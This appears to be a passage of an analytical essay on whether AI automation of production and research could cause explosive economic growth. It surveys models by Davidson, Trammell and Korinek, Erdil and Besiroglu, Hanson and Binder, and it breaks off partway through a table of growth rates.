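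The slowdown rules out the hyperbolic equation as a description of all economic history, but it is consistent with the theory behind the equation, under which growth should stop accelerating once extra output no longer leads to extra people. If population growth keeps falling, the supply of new researchers may fall too, and economic growth could slow further. Davidson put at least a 25% chance on the world economy growing so slowly by 2100 that it would take around 50 years to double.

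### Machines in place of people

Davidson argues that AI could restore the feedback between wealth and ideas that weakened when growth slowed. If AI systems could generate and apply ideas as well as people do, their ideas would lead to better computers, more efficient software and more wealth to spend on both. The economy could then run more AI systems, which would generate more ideas. The demographic transition would not interrupt this loop, because richer parents may want fewer children, but companies have no similar reason to want fewer profitable machines.

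The AI would need a very wide range of skills for this to work. Davidson mentions cutting-edge research, starting businesses and running factories. If some essential part of finding or applying ideas still needed people, their limited number could hold back the whole loop.

Davidson thinks the timing of the slowdown supports this argument, since growth stopped accelerating soon after the old loop broke. The timing is suggestive, but a one-time transition to industry would also have raised growth and then left it steady for a long period. Kremer's isolated regions are better evidence for the loop, because a theory in which technology advances regardless of population doesn't explain why larger regions got ahead. But they show at most that the loop worked among foragers and farmers, not how much doubling research effort would improve technology that is already advanced.

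The world economy has also never grown by 30% in a year, let alone doubled. This is not decisive, because for most of history it had never grown by 3% in a year either. Davidson argues that 120 years of steady growth are too few to rule out another increase in the growth rate. Davidson's suggestion to rely mainly on the recent trend for the near future, and to give the longer record more weight for more distant dates, seems sensible. In a survey that Davidson cites, every economist gave at least a 90% chance that growth in output per person would average less than 5% a year through 2100, but the survey had shown them growth rates only for the twentieth century.

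In 2021, Davidson put the chance of AI causing explosive growth this century at 10% or more. This estimate combined a chance of over 30% that human-level AI would arrive early enough with a chance of over one third that explosive growth would follow if it did. The 30% figure predates most of the recent progress in AI and now looks low. Economic history is mainly relevant to the one-third figure, but it can't settle it because no past economy could manufacture its own workers.

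## Automated production as a feedback loop

An economy that could manufacture machines to replace its workers would still have to use some of its output to build them. Its growth would depend on how much output went into new machines, how much each machine produced and how fast machines wore out. The standard growth model uses the same three quantities, so the easiest way to see the effect of automation is to change one assumption in that model.

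### From a fixed workforce to machine workers

Each year an economy reinvests a share *s* of its output *Y*, and a fraction δ of its capital *K* wears out. Capital therefore changes by *sY* − δ*K* a year. Dividing by *K* gives

growth rate of capital = *s* × *Y*/*K* − δ

Today, capital is worth roughly three years' output, people reinvest about a quarter of output, and about 5% of capital wears out each year. Capital therefore grows by 0.25 × 1/3 − 0.05, or about 3.3% a year.

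With a fixed workforce and unchanging technology, *Y*/*K* falls as machines accumulate, and this growth slows. It stops when capital reaches five years' output, since 0.25 × 1/5 − 0.05 is zero. If α is one third, the economy by that point has 2.2 times as much capital as at the start but produces only 29% more.

Labour is probably the only key input today that cannot readily grow in line with the economy, according to Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*. Under full automation it can, because part of the capital stock then consists of machine workers: robots, and computers running AI. If the mix of equipment and machine workers stays the same, doubling capital doubles output, so *Y*/*K* no longer falls. Calling this fixed ratio *q*, output equals *q* × *K* and grows as fast as capital:

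growth rate of output = *s* × *q* − δ

Trammell and Korinek interpret *q* as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year.

If *q* stays at one third, output grows exponentially at 3.3% a year indefinitely and doubles every 21 years, which is about as fast as the world economy already grows. So replacing workers with machines removes the slowdown, but does not by itself make growth explosive. Faster growth requires people to reinvest more or machines to produce more for their cost. Reinvesting half of output instead of a quarter would raise growth to about 12%. Raising *q* to 1 while still reinvesting a quarter would raise it to 20%.

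The feedback loop may work even if machines can't match people at everything. In Trammell and Korinek's survey, it depends on the elasticity of substitution between machines and workers, which measures how easily one can replace the other. If the elasticity is above 1, capital can eventually drive growth on its own, and labour's share of income falls towards zero. If it is below 1, the shortage of workers holds output back. They put today's value at no more than 1, so the condition for the loop is not yet met.

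### What a machine worker would have to cost

The value of *q* after automation depends heavily on the price of a machine that can do one worker's job. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate the effect using US figures for 2019: about $70 trillion of capital, 180 million workers and $20 trillion of output. They assume that AI can fully replace workers and that technology otherwise doesn't change. The table uses their production function and assumes that a quarter of output is reinvested, with 5% depreciation.

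| Cost of a machine that does one worker's job | Yearly output per dollar of capital | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| $15,000 | $1.51 | 33% |
| $50,000 | $0.65 | 11% |
| $150,000 | $0.30 | 2.6% |
| $270,000 | $0.20 | 0% |

Full automation could therefore bring explosive growth or none at all, depending on the price. The $15,000 in the top row is Erdil and Besiroglu's rough estimate of the cost, when they wrote, of computing hardware that performs as many calculations as a human brain. Estimates of the brain's computation vary widely, and one at the higher end would raise the cost tenfold, to the $150,000 in the third row. Output per dollar of capital would then be about the same as in the US economy today.

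The $15,000 figure also excludes robot bodies. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a price of around $100,000 for an industrial spot-welding robot. If every machine worker needed a body at that price, growth would be only about 4%. Many would not need one, and both computing and robots could become much cheaper. Erdil and Besiroglu also cite a halving of hardware prices about every two and a half years.

In their main calculation, they treat depreciation as negligible, but computer chips may last only a few years. If a third of the computing hardware wore out each year, growth in the top row would fall from 33% to about 13%. They point out that higher saving could make up for this, since reinvesting 40% of output would still produce growth of about 30% even if 30% of all capital wore out each year.

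Turning investment into working factories also takes time. Erdil and Besiroglu model this delay and conclude that it reduces growth only slightly. By their equations, an average delay of one year would lower growth from 30% to 24%, and a delay of three years to 19%. That is a larger loss than they imply, although growth would still be several times today's rate.

Businesses would start buying machine workers at far higher prices than those in the table. In one of Trammell and Korinek's models, robots become profitable once the economy has enough capital per human worker. With the same US figures, a machine that fully replaced an average worker would pay for itself at any price up to about $900,000. Rising wages would keep raising that limit. Trammell and Korinek therefore argue that if such machines are possible at any cost, they will eventually become profitable, even if AI stops improving.

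Machines could be profitable without sustaining growth. At $900,000, a machine worker would earn its owner about 9% of its price each year, before depreciation. If owners reinvested a quarter of that, they would add about 2% to the capital stock each year, while 5% wore out. Only below about $270,000 would reinvestment replace worn-out machines and still expand the stock. Between those two prices, companies would have good reason to automate, but the economy would still need human workers or better technology to keep growing.

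### Who pays for the machines

The formula treats the reinvested share *s* as fixed, but automation changes who receives income, and people with different sources of income save at different rates. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, Edhan and Hellman (2026) ask when automation can finance itself. In their model, machine workers are "labour-like in production" but "capital-like in accumulation", so they replace people's work and earn income for investors. "Breakaway" occurs when savings from the income of equipment and machine workers can pay for upkeep and further automation. Before that, automation depends partly on human workers' savings, so it can reduce its own funding by lowering their wages.

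With the rough values above, replacing worn-out capital takes 15% of output. If capital earns a third of all income, as an α of one third implies in a competitive economy, its owners would have to reinvest 45% of their income just to cover replacement. Under full automation, they would receive all the income and have to reinvest only 15% of it. Edhan and Hellman find that a shift of income towards machines can strengthen breakaway even when the latest step in automation slightly reduces output.

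Total saving could still rise or fall. Trammell and Korinek note that people who live mainly on capital income currently save more than wage earners, but other economists have modelled economies in which retirees own most of the capital and are keen to spend it. In the formula, even a small change in the reinvested share matters when *q* is low. If *q* is one third, lowering the share from 25% to 15% ends growth.

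### How rising productivity bends the curve

Without better technology, an automated economy can only make more of the same things. In an interview with Epoch AI, Trammell illustrated this limit with an imaginary Mongol empire whose only consumer good is horses. Its people would rather have five horses than one, but no number of horses would make them as well off as a middle-class American. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that there is some truth in this kind of objection, but reply that existing goods still leave a lot of room for growth, because giving everyone the living standards of their country's richest residents would raise output enormously.

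If machines did the work, better technology would also raise the growth rate itself, because higher productivity raises *q*, which is part of that rate. If each machine can build more machines in a year than before, capital grows faster in every later year. With a fixed workforce, productivity that improves at a steady rate gives only steady growth in output.

The table below starts from the same rough values as before and compares three assumptions about *q*. In the second column, *q* stays fixed. In the third, it rises by 1% a year regardless of the size of the economy. In the last, it rises by 23% each time capital doubles, which is also 1% a year at the start.

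| Year | Growth with fixed productivity | Growth with productivity rising 1% a year | Growth with productivity rising with capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.3% | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| 20 | 3.3% | 6.2% | 7.6% |
| 40 | 3.3% | 8.4% | 17% |
| 50 | 3.3% | 9.7% | 36% |
| 60 | 3.3% | 11% | about 400% |

If productivity rises by 1% a year however fast the economy grows, growth accelerates without limit, but output remains finite at every date. Trammell and Korinek call this double-exponential growth. If productivity instead rises with the amount of capital, faster growth brings the next productivity improvement sooner, which speeds up growth again. Output then reaches infinity after 61 years, so growth is hyperbolic.

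Rising productivity therefore turns the exponential into a hyperbola only if the productivity gains themselves depend on the size of the economy. Erdil and Besiroglu derive a general rule for this. Suppose that all the inputs to production are accumulable and that doubling them multiplies output by 2^*d*. Then, with a constant share of output reinvested and no depreciation,

d*Y*/d*t* is proportional to *Y*^(2 − 1/*d*)

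This is the hyperbolic equation with *b* = 1 − 1/*d*. Under constant returns, *d* is 1 and *b* is zero, so growth is exponential. If investment can also accumulate technology as easily as machines, doubling everything quadruples output, so *d* is 2 and *b* is 0.5, as in the earlier worked example of hyperbolic growth. Technology is probably harder to accumulate than machines because ideas become harder to find, and this lowers *b* or removes the acceleration.

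Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth this century at about even if AI can do most or all of the work in the economy. They consider any estimate below 20% unreasonably low. They are confident partly because many different growth models predict explosive growth under full automation. But these models are not fully independent, since they all assume that machine workers are affordable and that nothing else essential is scarce.

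### When growth speeds up and then levels off

Scarce inputs can turn accelerating growth back into steady growth. Trammell and Korinek add a fixed natural resource, which they call land, that receives 5% of income. Automation then raises the share of income going to inputs that can be accumulated from about a third to 95%. If technology improves by 1% a year for reasons outside the model, long-run growth rises from 1.5% to 20% a year and stays there.

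Reaching that rate could take a very long time. If the economy starts with today's ratio of capital to output, growth in this model is about 4% at first and reaches only 8% after 55 years. The transition would be much faster if automation also made machines cheap enough to raise *q* immediately. In Trammell and Korinek's analysis, a 5% resource share would not prevent hyperbolic growth if machines also did enough of the research to speed up technological progress. But they expect natural resources to limit output more strongly in the long run unless technology keeps reducing the need for those resources.

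In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), Hanson predicts a much larger and faster change. In the basic model, machines become able to do any human job, and they take over those jobs once they are cheap enough. Hanson deliberately assumes diminishing returns even when all inputs grow together, which rules out endless acceleration. Hanson also assumes that general technology improves by 1% a year, the human population grows by 1.5% a year, and computer prices halve every two years.

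Before machines replace workers, the model's growth rate is

(1% + 0.38% + 0.69%) / 0.48 = 4.3%

The three terms in brackets come from general technology, population growth and cheaper computers. Dividing by 0.48 accounts for reinvestment, which magnifies all three. Once machines replace workers, the calculation becomes

(1% + 9.36%) / 0.23 = 45%

Population growth no longer contributes, because human labour is now a negligible part of the total. The contribution from cheaper computers rises from 0.69% to 9.36% because they now make labour cheaper too. The divisor falls to 0.23 because labour can now be accumulated like capital, so reinvestment magnifies growth more. The economy's doubling time shortens from 16 years to 18 months and then stays constant. If a fifth of the original labour share stayed reserved for humans, the doubling time would be 27 months.

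Most of this jump depends on computers getting cheaper. If their price stopped falling, the second calculation would give 1% / 0.23, or 4.3%, the same as before automation. Hanson's model therefore supports the earlier conclusion that replacing workers is not enough, and that machine workers must also be cheap or keep getting cheaper. The model also leaves out depreciation and assumes new machines can be used immediately, and both simplifications overstate growth.

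Hanson also tried a version of the model in which technology improves with production experience. In that version, moving just one percentage point of output from human labour to computers made growth accelerate without limit. A model this sensitive is a poor basis for a forecast, but it shows how much the results depend on whether faster growth also speeds up technological progress. Hanson left that link out of the main estimate to be conservative.

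### Unbounded growth while people still work

In the models so far, machines can already replace people, or at least substitute for them easily. In *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026), the economy automates itself gradually. Output combines many different tasks, each of which can be done by people or machines. Doing a task generates data that makes machines better at it, whether a person or a machine does it. More data brings diminishing returns, but data never wears out.

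If the amount of capital is fixed, this process is slow. When tasks are hard to substitute for one another, machines eventually take over almost all of them, but automating the last few takes a very long time, and growth fades to zero. In one simulation, automation slows markedly once machines do about 95% of tasks.

The result changes when the economy can also reinvest output in more capital. More machines produce more output, more output generates more data, and the data makes every machine more productive. Farboodi and colleagues show that productivity then rises as a power of output, *Y*^ω, with ω > 0. Substituting this for *q* in the growth formula gives the hyperbolic equation, with *b* at least as large as ω once depreciation becomes negligible. Output becomes infinite at a finite date, and production is fully automated by then.

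At any given moment before that date, machines and workers can be complements, with an elasticity of substitution below 1. Trammell and Korinek's condition for growth driven by capital, which such an elasticity would seem not to meet, applies to a fixed division of tasks between people and machines. Here the division keeps changing. When output from a task that people still do is scarce, more labour goes into that task. The extra labour generates more data for training machines to do the task, until they can do it more cheaply than people.

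This result means that the complementarity between machines and workers today does not rule out explosive growth later. But it depends on the strong assumptions that machines can learn every task from data and that their productivity at each one can rise without limit. Farboodi and colleagues call the step from fewer AI errors to higher economic productivity a substantial assumption. They also acknowledge that ordinary work does not yet produce enough usable data for some tasks, so AI companies hire professionals such as lawyers and doctors to create it. If even a few essential tasks still required human workers, the limited number of people able to do them would again hold back output.

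## Automated research and the threshold for accelerating growth

Most of the models in the previous section take productivity gains as given. Lasting gains come largely from research, which machines could also do. If they did, growth would depend on how much adding researchers speeds up progress and how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

### Steady growth with human researchers

Many growth models describe research with an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995. If *A* is technology and *L* is the number of researchers, then

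d*A*/d*t* = *c* × *L*^λ × *A*^(1−β)

Dividing by *A* gives the percentage growth rate of technology, *c* × *L*^λ / *A*^β. The constant *c* sets the overall productivity of research.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures the returns to research effort. Doubling the number of researchers multiplies the speed of progress by 2^λ. Jones took λ to be at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work and have to coordinate. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With the same number of researchers, each doubling of technology divides its growth rate by 2^β.

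If the number of researchers never changes and β is above zero, growth fades as technology improves. To keep it constant, the number of researchers has to rise just fast enough to offset the growing difficulty, which gives

growth rate of *A* = (λ/β) × growth rate of *L*

If λ is 0.8 and β is 0.5, for example, a research workforce that grows by 1% a year produces steady technological growth of 1.6% a year. Computer hardware, agriculture and drug development have all needed much more research labour over time to sustain the same rate of progress. As long as researchers are people, better technology does little to increase their number, so it cannot do much to speed up further progress.

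### Software that improves software

If AI systems can do all the work of AI research, the number of researchers depends on how many systems the available chips can run. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates this number for OpenAI. The company has enough computing power to generate about ten trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day, and AI systems use roughly 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a human researcher one working day. That equals the work of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, whereas leading AI companies employ thousands. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems would cost no more to run than current ones.

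When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. *L* is then proportional to *A*, and substituting this into Jones's equation gives

d*A*/d*t* is proportional to *A*^(1+λ−β)

This is the hyperbolic equation with *b* = λ − β. Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β, or λ/β is above 1. The table shows a case on each side of this threshold, assuming the first doubling of software efficiency takes a year.

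| | λ = 0.8, β = 0.5 | λ = 0.5, β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of one doubling on research effort | × 1.74 | × 1.41 |
| Effect of one doubling on difficulty | × 1.41 | × 1.74 |
| Effect of one doubling on the growth rate | × 1.23 | × 0.81 |
| Time for the first ten doublings | 4.7 years | 30 years |
| Time for the eleventh doubling | 6 weeks | 8 years |

With λ at 0.8 and β at 0.5, the equation's solution reaches infinity after 5.3 years. The same values gave steady growth with human researchers, so a long history of steady growth doesn't show that growth would stay steady if research were automated.

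### Estimates of λ and β

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates λ/β from the history of AI research. According to Chan and colleagues, the paper's central estimates for three subfields lie between 1.2 and 1.9, all above the threshold. But the 90% ranges are 0.73 to 2.1, 0.38 to 2.7 and 1.07 to 3.2, and the first two include values at which progress would fade.

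λ averages 1.40 across the subfields and β averages 1.01, which makes *b* 0.39. Chan and colleagues combine this with an estimate that software improvements currently double the efficiency of AI training every 4.5 months. Under full automation, with no other bottlenecks, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

A λ of 1.40 looks too high, since it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress, even though some of their work would be duplicated. If λ were 1 and the ratio of λ to β stayed the same, *b* would be 0.28, and the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months instead of 17.

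The data have other weaknesses. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the people who published papers in each field, which misses contributions from neighbouring fields. Their estimates also use the efficiency of training AI systems, whereas the number of automated researchers depends more directly on the efficiency of running them. Most estimates leave out improvements made after the main stage of training, so the true returns could be higher.

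Computing power is a bigger problem. AI companies were buying many more chips throughout the period, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from the chips. Researchers also need chips for experiments. Ho and Whitfill consider a case in which research effort depends on computing power with an exponent of about two thirds and on labour with an exponent of about one third. Doubling the number of AI researchers without adding chips then raises research effort by only 26%. The effective returns fall to about a third of the original estimate, which is below the threshold.

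More efficient software might solve this problem by reducing the computing power each experiment needs, but only if researchers can keep learning from small experiments as the largest AI systems grow. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily labour can replace computing power in research. The two versions of their model gave very different results. From this limited evidence, Chan and colleagues conclude that software alone could not produce an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but they think it is unclear whether experiments have to grow that way.

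Even the speed of past software progress is uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that some earlier analyses underestimated it, which would make an explosion more likely. But those analyses also didn't account for improvements that have large effects only in systems trained with a lot of computing power. Progress of that kind would slow if companies stopped adding chips. Because the errors are large in both directions, the evidence doesn't establish whether λ exceeds β.

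### How close current AI research is to the threshold

AI can speed up research without fully automating it. Anthropic reports that in August 2026 AI completed 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates whether such partial automation is already enough for AI progress to keep accelerating without more staff or chips.

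They measure AI capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. On their figures, doubling the efficiency of AI algorithms adds about 4.5 points to the index. They also estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both grown about threefold a year, so a given percentage increase in research effort eventually raises efficiency by about the same percentage. For the loop to sustain itself, a 4.5-point gain must therefore roughly double research effort, which means an increase of about 15% per point.

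The actual gain seems to be smaller. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than the company's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when the benefits of AI for engineers were still unclear. Anthropic engineers later reported that AI made them four times as productive, or about 9% more productive per point when spread over 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely too high, and a twofold gain would mean only 4% per point.

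Their comparison depends heavily on how fast algorithms have been improving. Estimates of improvement across the whole process of building an AI system range from 3.5-fold to tenfold a year. If the tenfold figure is right and research inputs still grew threefold, the threshold falls to about 7% per point, below the 9% estimate. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the gain per point to rise as AI improves. Their finding that AI research was below the threshold is therefore plausible but uncertain, and it may not hold for long.

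### Linked research sectors

An economy can be above the threshold as a whole even if software research alone is below it. Suppose λ is 0.5 and β is 0.8. With a fixed number of chips, a 1% improvement in software raises the speed of further improvement by only 0.7%, so software's percentage growth rate falls. Suppose also that 1% more AI workers raise output by 0.6%, and that a constant share of output goes into new chips. With fixed software, 1% more chips would mean 1% more AI workers, but would speed up the addition of new chips by only 0.6%, so the percentage growth rate of chips would fall too.

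If software gets 1% better and the number of chips also rises by 1%, software improves 1.2% faster, 0.7% because of the better software and 0.5% because there are more chips to run AI researchers. The economy also adds chips 1.2% faster, because better software and more chips each raise output by 0.6%. Both speeds rise by more than the 1% increase in software and chips, so growth accelerates.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, build a model of the whole economy around such links. Separate research sectors improve technologies such as AI algorithms and computing hardware, while other sectors produce goods and services. AI can do some of the tasks in each sector. The model has two kinds of feedback loop:

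- In the technological loop, better algorithms and chips provide more AI researchers, who improve algorithms, chips and other technologies.
- In the economic loop, higher output pays for more computing power and further research.

Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. "Explosive" here means that output in the model becomes infinite at a finite date, whereas the usual 30% threshold concerns only the speed of growth. To extend the example above to many sectors, the mathematical test uses a matrix of the percentage effects that each technology and input has on every other. Growth accelerates if the matrix's largest eigenvalue is above 1, and in the example it is 1.2.

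To apply the test, one needs only labour's current share of income, the strength of diminishing returns in each research sector and the share of tasks that AI has automated. In Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, the main results are:

- If AI automates the same share of tasks in every sector, growth becomes explosive once that share reaches 13%.
- Automating 8% of tasks doubles the economy's long-run growth rate.
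- Automating a task in hardware research does about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating a task in the production of final goods, because diminishing returns have been much weaker in hardware than in other sectors.

Growth rises from doubled at 8% to explosive at 13% because each gain passes through the loops repeatedly. If every round returns half of the previous gain, the total is twice the initial gain. If every round returns nine-tenths, the total is ten times the initial gain, and if it returns the whole gain, the total has no limit.

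Just above the threshold, output could take many decades to become infinite, so passing it would not necessarily bring a sudden change. In another simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of tasks elsewhere leads to infinite output within six years. Both this result and the 13% threshold leave out bottlenecks.

### Why the threshold is only 13%

The low threshold depends on the model's use of a Cobb–Douglas function to combine tasks, the same form as the production function introduced earlier. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is therefore exactly 1, so more of one task can always make up for a shortage of another, although the amount needed rises as the shortage worsens.

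Suppose AI does 13% of all tasks, weighted by importance, and people do the rest. A thousandfold increase in AI's work raises the combined result by a factor of 1,000^0.13, or about 2.5. A second thousandfold increase multiplies it by 2.5 again, and this can continue without limit even if people do no more work than before.

If the elasticity were 0.5, the same thousandfold increase would raise the combined result by only 15%, and further increases would add almost nothing because the tasks people still did would limit the total. A loop that depended on endless gains from 13% of tasks would therefore stop.

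Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption rules out this kind of bottleneck, which they consider an important part of the economics of AI. They call their result "a statement about possibility". They also show that growth can still become explosive if AI keeps automating new tasks fast enough, although Jones and Tonetti argue that hard-to-automate tasks would greatly slow the process.

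The 13% is therefore a poor guide to when growth might start to accelerate. It also applies to every sector at once, so Anthropic's figure of 26% for its own research doesn't mean the economy has passed the threshold. The model is more useful for showing that software research, chip research and production reinforce one another, so estimates of λ and β for software alone may understate the chance of acceleration.

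### From output to computing power and back

Cunningham and colleagues examine the economic loop in more detail. Companies can use the extra chips to train AI systems, run experiments and operate AI researchers, all of which make AI more capable. Extra output also generates more data for training.

This loop could in principle sustain itself without any improvement in algorithms. Suppose a 1% increase in capabilities raises output by *x*%, and a 1% increase in both training chips and data raises capabilities by *y*%. If a constant share of output pays for both, progress accelerates when *x* × *y* is above 1. Better algorithms make this easier, because they add to the gains from chips and data.

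Output in this model can mean a country's GDP or a single AI company's revenue. The loop is clearly operating for AI companies. Their revenue has about tripled each year, and they can spend it on chips, although investors still provide most of the money they spend.

There is much less evidence for the loop in the economy as a whole. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. That gain is far too small to pay for a rapid expansion of computing power. AI companies can keep growing for a while by attracting investment and a larger share of spending, but eventually they would need the economy to grow too.

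AI might also improve much faster at research on algorithms than at other work. Computers can quickly check whether a change makes an algorithm more efficient, but many jobs have no such test. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow capabilities, which speed up AI research, from broad ones, which raise output. Narrow capabilities could accelerate while broad capabilities and the economy improved at an ordinary pace. Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating research would speed up an economic transformation but might not cause one without automated production.

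### Where research loops saturate

In Jones's equation, doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same factor, even if there are already millions of them. Trammell (2026) considers this implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would need several rounds of designing, installing and testing improvements. Better tools, such as an accurate simulation of the factory, would let more of them work usefully at the same time.

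Trammell therefore adds a third quantity to λ and β, which is how quickly technology raises the limit on how much research can usefully happen in parallel. If this limit rises at least as fast as the supply of AI researchers, the original condition still holds. If it rises more slowly than that supply but faster than technology itself, an explosion still happens, but takes longer. If it rises only fast enough to support exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely. Researchers have barely begun to study which of these cases is most realistic.

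Steps that take a fixed amount of time could slow the loop much sooner. Chan and colleagues calculate that software efficiency would double every two weeks once progress is ten times as fast as today. Training a leading AI system can take three months or more, so each training run would have to deliver six or seven doublings. Companies could shorten the runs or keep improving an existing system after its main training, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how much these methods can help.

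Ord expects such delays to change the shape of growth before AI reaches its ultimate limits. At first, AI capabilities grow exponentially at a pace set by human researchers. As AI takes over more of the work, each round of improvement takes less time and growth accelerates. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth may settle into a much faster exponential. Finally, the improvements run out and capabilities level off.

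Capabilities could level off well below any ultimate limit to intelligence. Ord lists possible causes including missing training data and the limits of silicon chips and neural networks. An explosion could also stall early because of weaknesses in the AI system that started it. Even so, a loop that made research only ten times as fast would deliver a decade of progress each year until the improvements ran out.

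Nobody knows how much more efficient AI software can become. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that after AI takes over AI research, software could become between a million and ten million billion times as efficient, equivalent to 6 to 16 years of AI progress at the recent pace. Even the lower end would let existing chips run a million times as many AI workers, if all the gains went into reducing the computing power each worker needs. Once software reached its limits, the AI workforce could grow only as fast as factories produced more or better chips.

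## Whether a fully automated economy could double every year

A fully automated economy would double in a year if its growth rate, *s* × *q* − δ, equaled 0.69, where *s* is the share of output reinvested, *q* is yearly output per dollar of capital, and δ is the depreciation rate. If people reinvested everything and 5% of capital wore out each year, *q* would have to be at least 0.74, so productive capital could be worth no more than about 1.35 years of output. That limit would fall to eight months of output if people reinvested half, and to four months if they reinvested a quarter, as they do today.

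Capital today is worth about three years' output. At that ratio, an economy that reinvested everything would take about two and a half years to double. But that capital includes houses and other assets that factories don't need. In *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder puts the capital that US industry relies on at about $34 trillion, including public roads, water systems and power plants. Output is about $20 trillion a year, so the ratio is only 1.7 years. That is still too high for the economy to double every year. Industrial equipment also wears out at 10–20% a year, which lowers the maximum ratio for yearly doubling to about 1.3 years.

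However, the ratio could fall. Many factories stand idle at night and at weekends, and their machines would produce more if they ran for longer. The ratio would also change if the economy made more machines and fewer consumer goods, or if robots turned out to be expensive. Binder works through these effects industry by industry.

### What the input-output tables record

Input-output tables show what each industry buys from every other industry. They list, for example, what aluminium smelters spend on electricity, ore and machining, and what aircraft manufacturers spend on aluminium. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points, according to Binder.

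The latest detailed US tables cover 2017. Binder uses 398 industries and combines the tables with government data on the buildings and equipment each industry owns and how fast they wear out. For every pair of industries, this gives three numbers:

- how much of the first industry's product the second uses up for each dollar of its output, such as the steel in a car
- how much of that product the second industry must own as capital to produce a dollar of output a year, such as the presses in a car factory
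- how much it must buy each year to replace capital that wears out.

The tables' entries are in dollars, but the calculation is about physical output. If each industry sold its product at a single price, the growth rate would be the same in dollars as in tonnes or kilowatt-hours, because changing the unit for steel changes the amount made and the amount used by the same factor. In practice, each industry sells many products, and the tables average over the differences between them. Binder's result for the United States falls from 0.61 to 0.54 a year with coarser tables that divide the economy into only 45 industries.

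### From the tables to a growth rate

A two-industry economy shows how the maximum reproduction rate follows from such numbers. Suppose it has 300 identical machines and needs no workers. Each machine in the steelworks makes 10 tonnes of steel a year. Each machine in the machine factory builds one new machine a year, using 5 tonnes of steel.

In an economy with 100 machines making steel and 200 building more machines, the steelworks produce 1,000 tonnes a year, exactly enough to build 200 new machines. If 5% of the 300 machines wear out that year, the economy loses 15 and has a net gain of 185. It therefore grows at a continuous rate of 0.62 per year and doubles in 1.1 years.

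No other division of the machines gives faster growth. If 200 machines made steel and 100 built machines, the machine works could use only 500 of the 2,000 tonnes produced, and growth would fall to 28%. The best division also depends on technology. If poorer ore halved each steelworks machine's output, the best division would be 150 machines in each industry, and growth would fall to 45%.

With 398 industries, the same balance has to hold for every product at once:

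*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*

Here *x* lists the output of each industry. *Ax* is what the industries use up, *Dx* replaces worn-out capital, and *gBx* is the new capital they need to grow at the rate *g*. The maximum reproduction rate is the largest *g* for which some mix of industries satisfies the equation with nothing left for consumption. John von Neumann worked out the theory in a 1945 paper.

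This mix is very different from today's. In Binder's calculation, construction rises from 5% of output to 20%, machinery from 1% to 17%, and primary metals from 0.6% to 7%. Shops, hospitals and restaurants almost disappear because they do not help to make more machines. The calculated growth rate is therefore for an economy designed to reproduce itself, which today's economy would first have to become.

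### Replacing workers with robots and computers

Binder first calculates growth as if labour were free, then adds the cost of machines to replace workers. Robots with $30,000 bodies, controlled by computers in a data centre, replace physical workers. Each robot does the work of about four people, because it can work almost all 8,760 hours in a year and a person works about 2,000.

Binder assumes that matching a human brain takes a thousand trillion calculations a second. A server with eight AI chips can do about thirty times that and costs $425,000, including its share of the data centre. Because it runs around the clock, it replaces about 130 workers.

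These figures come to about $7,500 of robot body and $3,300 of computing per physical worker. The total of roughly $11,000 is below the lowest price in the earlier table based on Erdil and Besiroglu's model, mainly because Binder counts the machines' longer working hours.

At these prices, replacing workers hardly slows growth. With plants running around the clock, the maximum growth rate falls from 0.85 per year with free labour to 0.79. If robots and computing both cost ten times as much, it falls to 0.46, and the doubling time rises from under 11 months to 18, although Binder later wrote that a tenfold increase would not affect growth significantly.

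Computing could cost more than that, because the plausible range for the brain's computation spans a factor of ten thousand. If the true requirement were a hundred times the central estimate, computing alone would cost about $330,000 per worker. In a reply to readers, Binder, posting as djbinder, accepts that a cost a thousand times higher could be "a strong drag on economic growth", but expects falling computing costs to remove that drag fairly soon.

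### How fast the economy could double

The table shows the maximum continuous growth rate per year as Binder adds each cost to the ones above it. "Emergency use" means running plants around the clock, as in wartime, with realistic stops for maintenance. "Nonstop" means every plant runs every hour of the year, which is a theoretical limit.

| Cost added | Today's plant use | Emergency use | Nonstop |
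|---|---|---|---|
| None (free labour) | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
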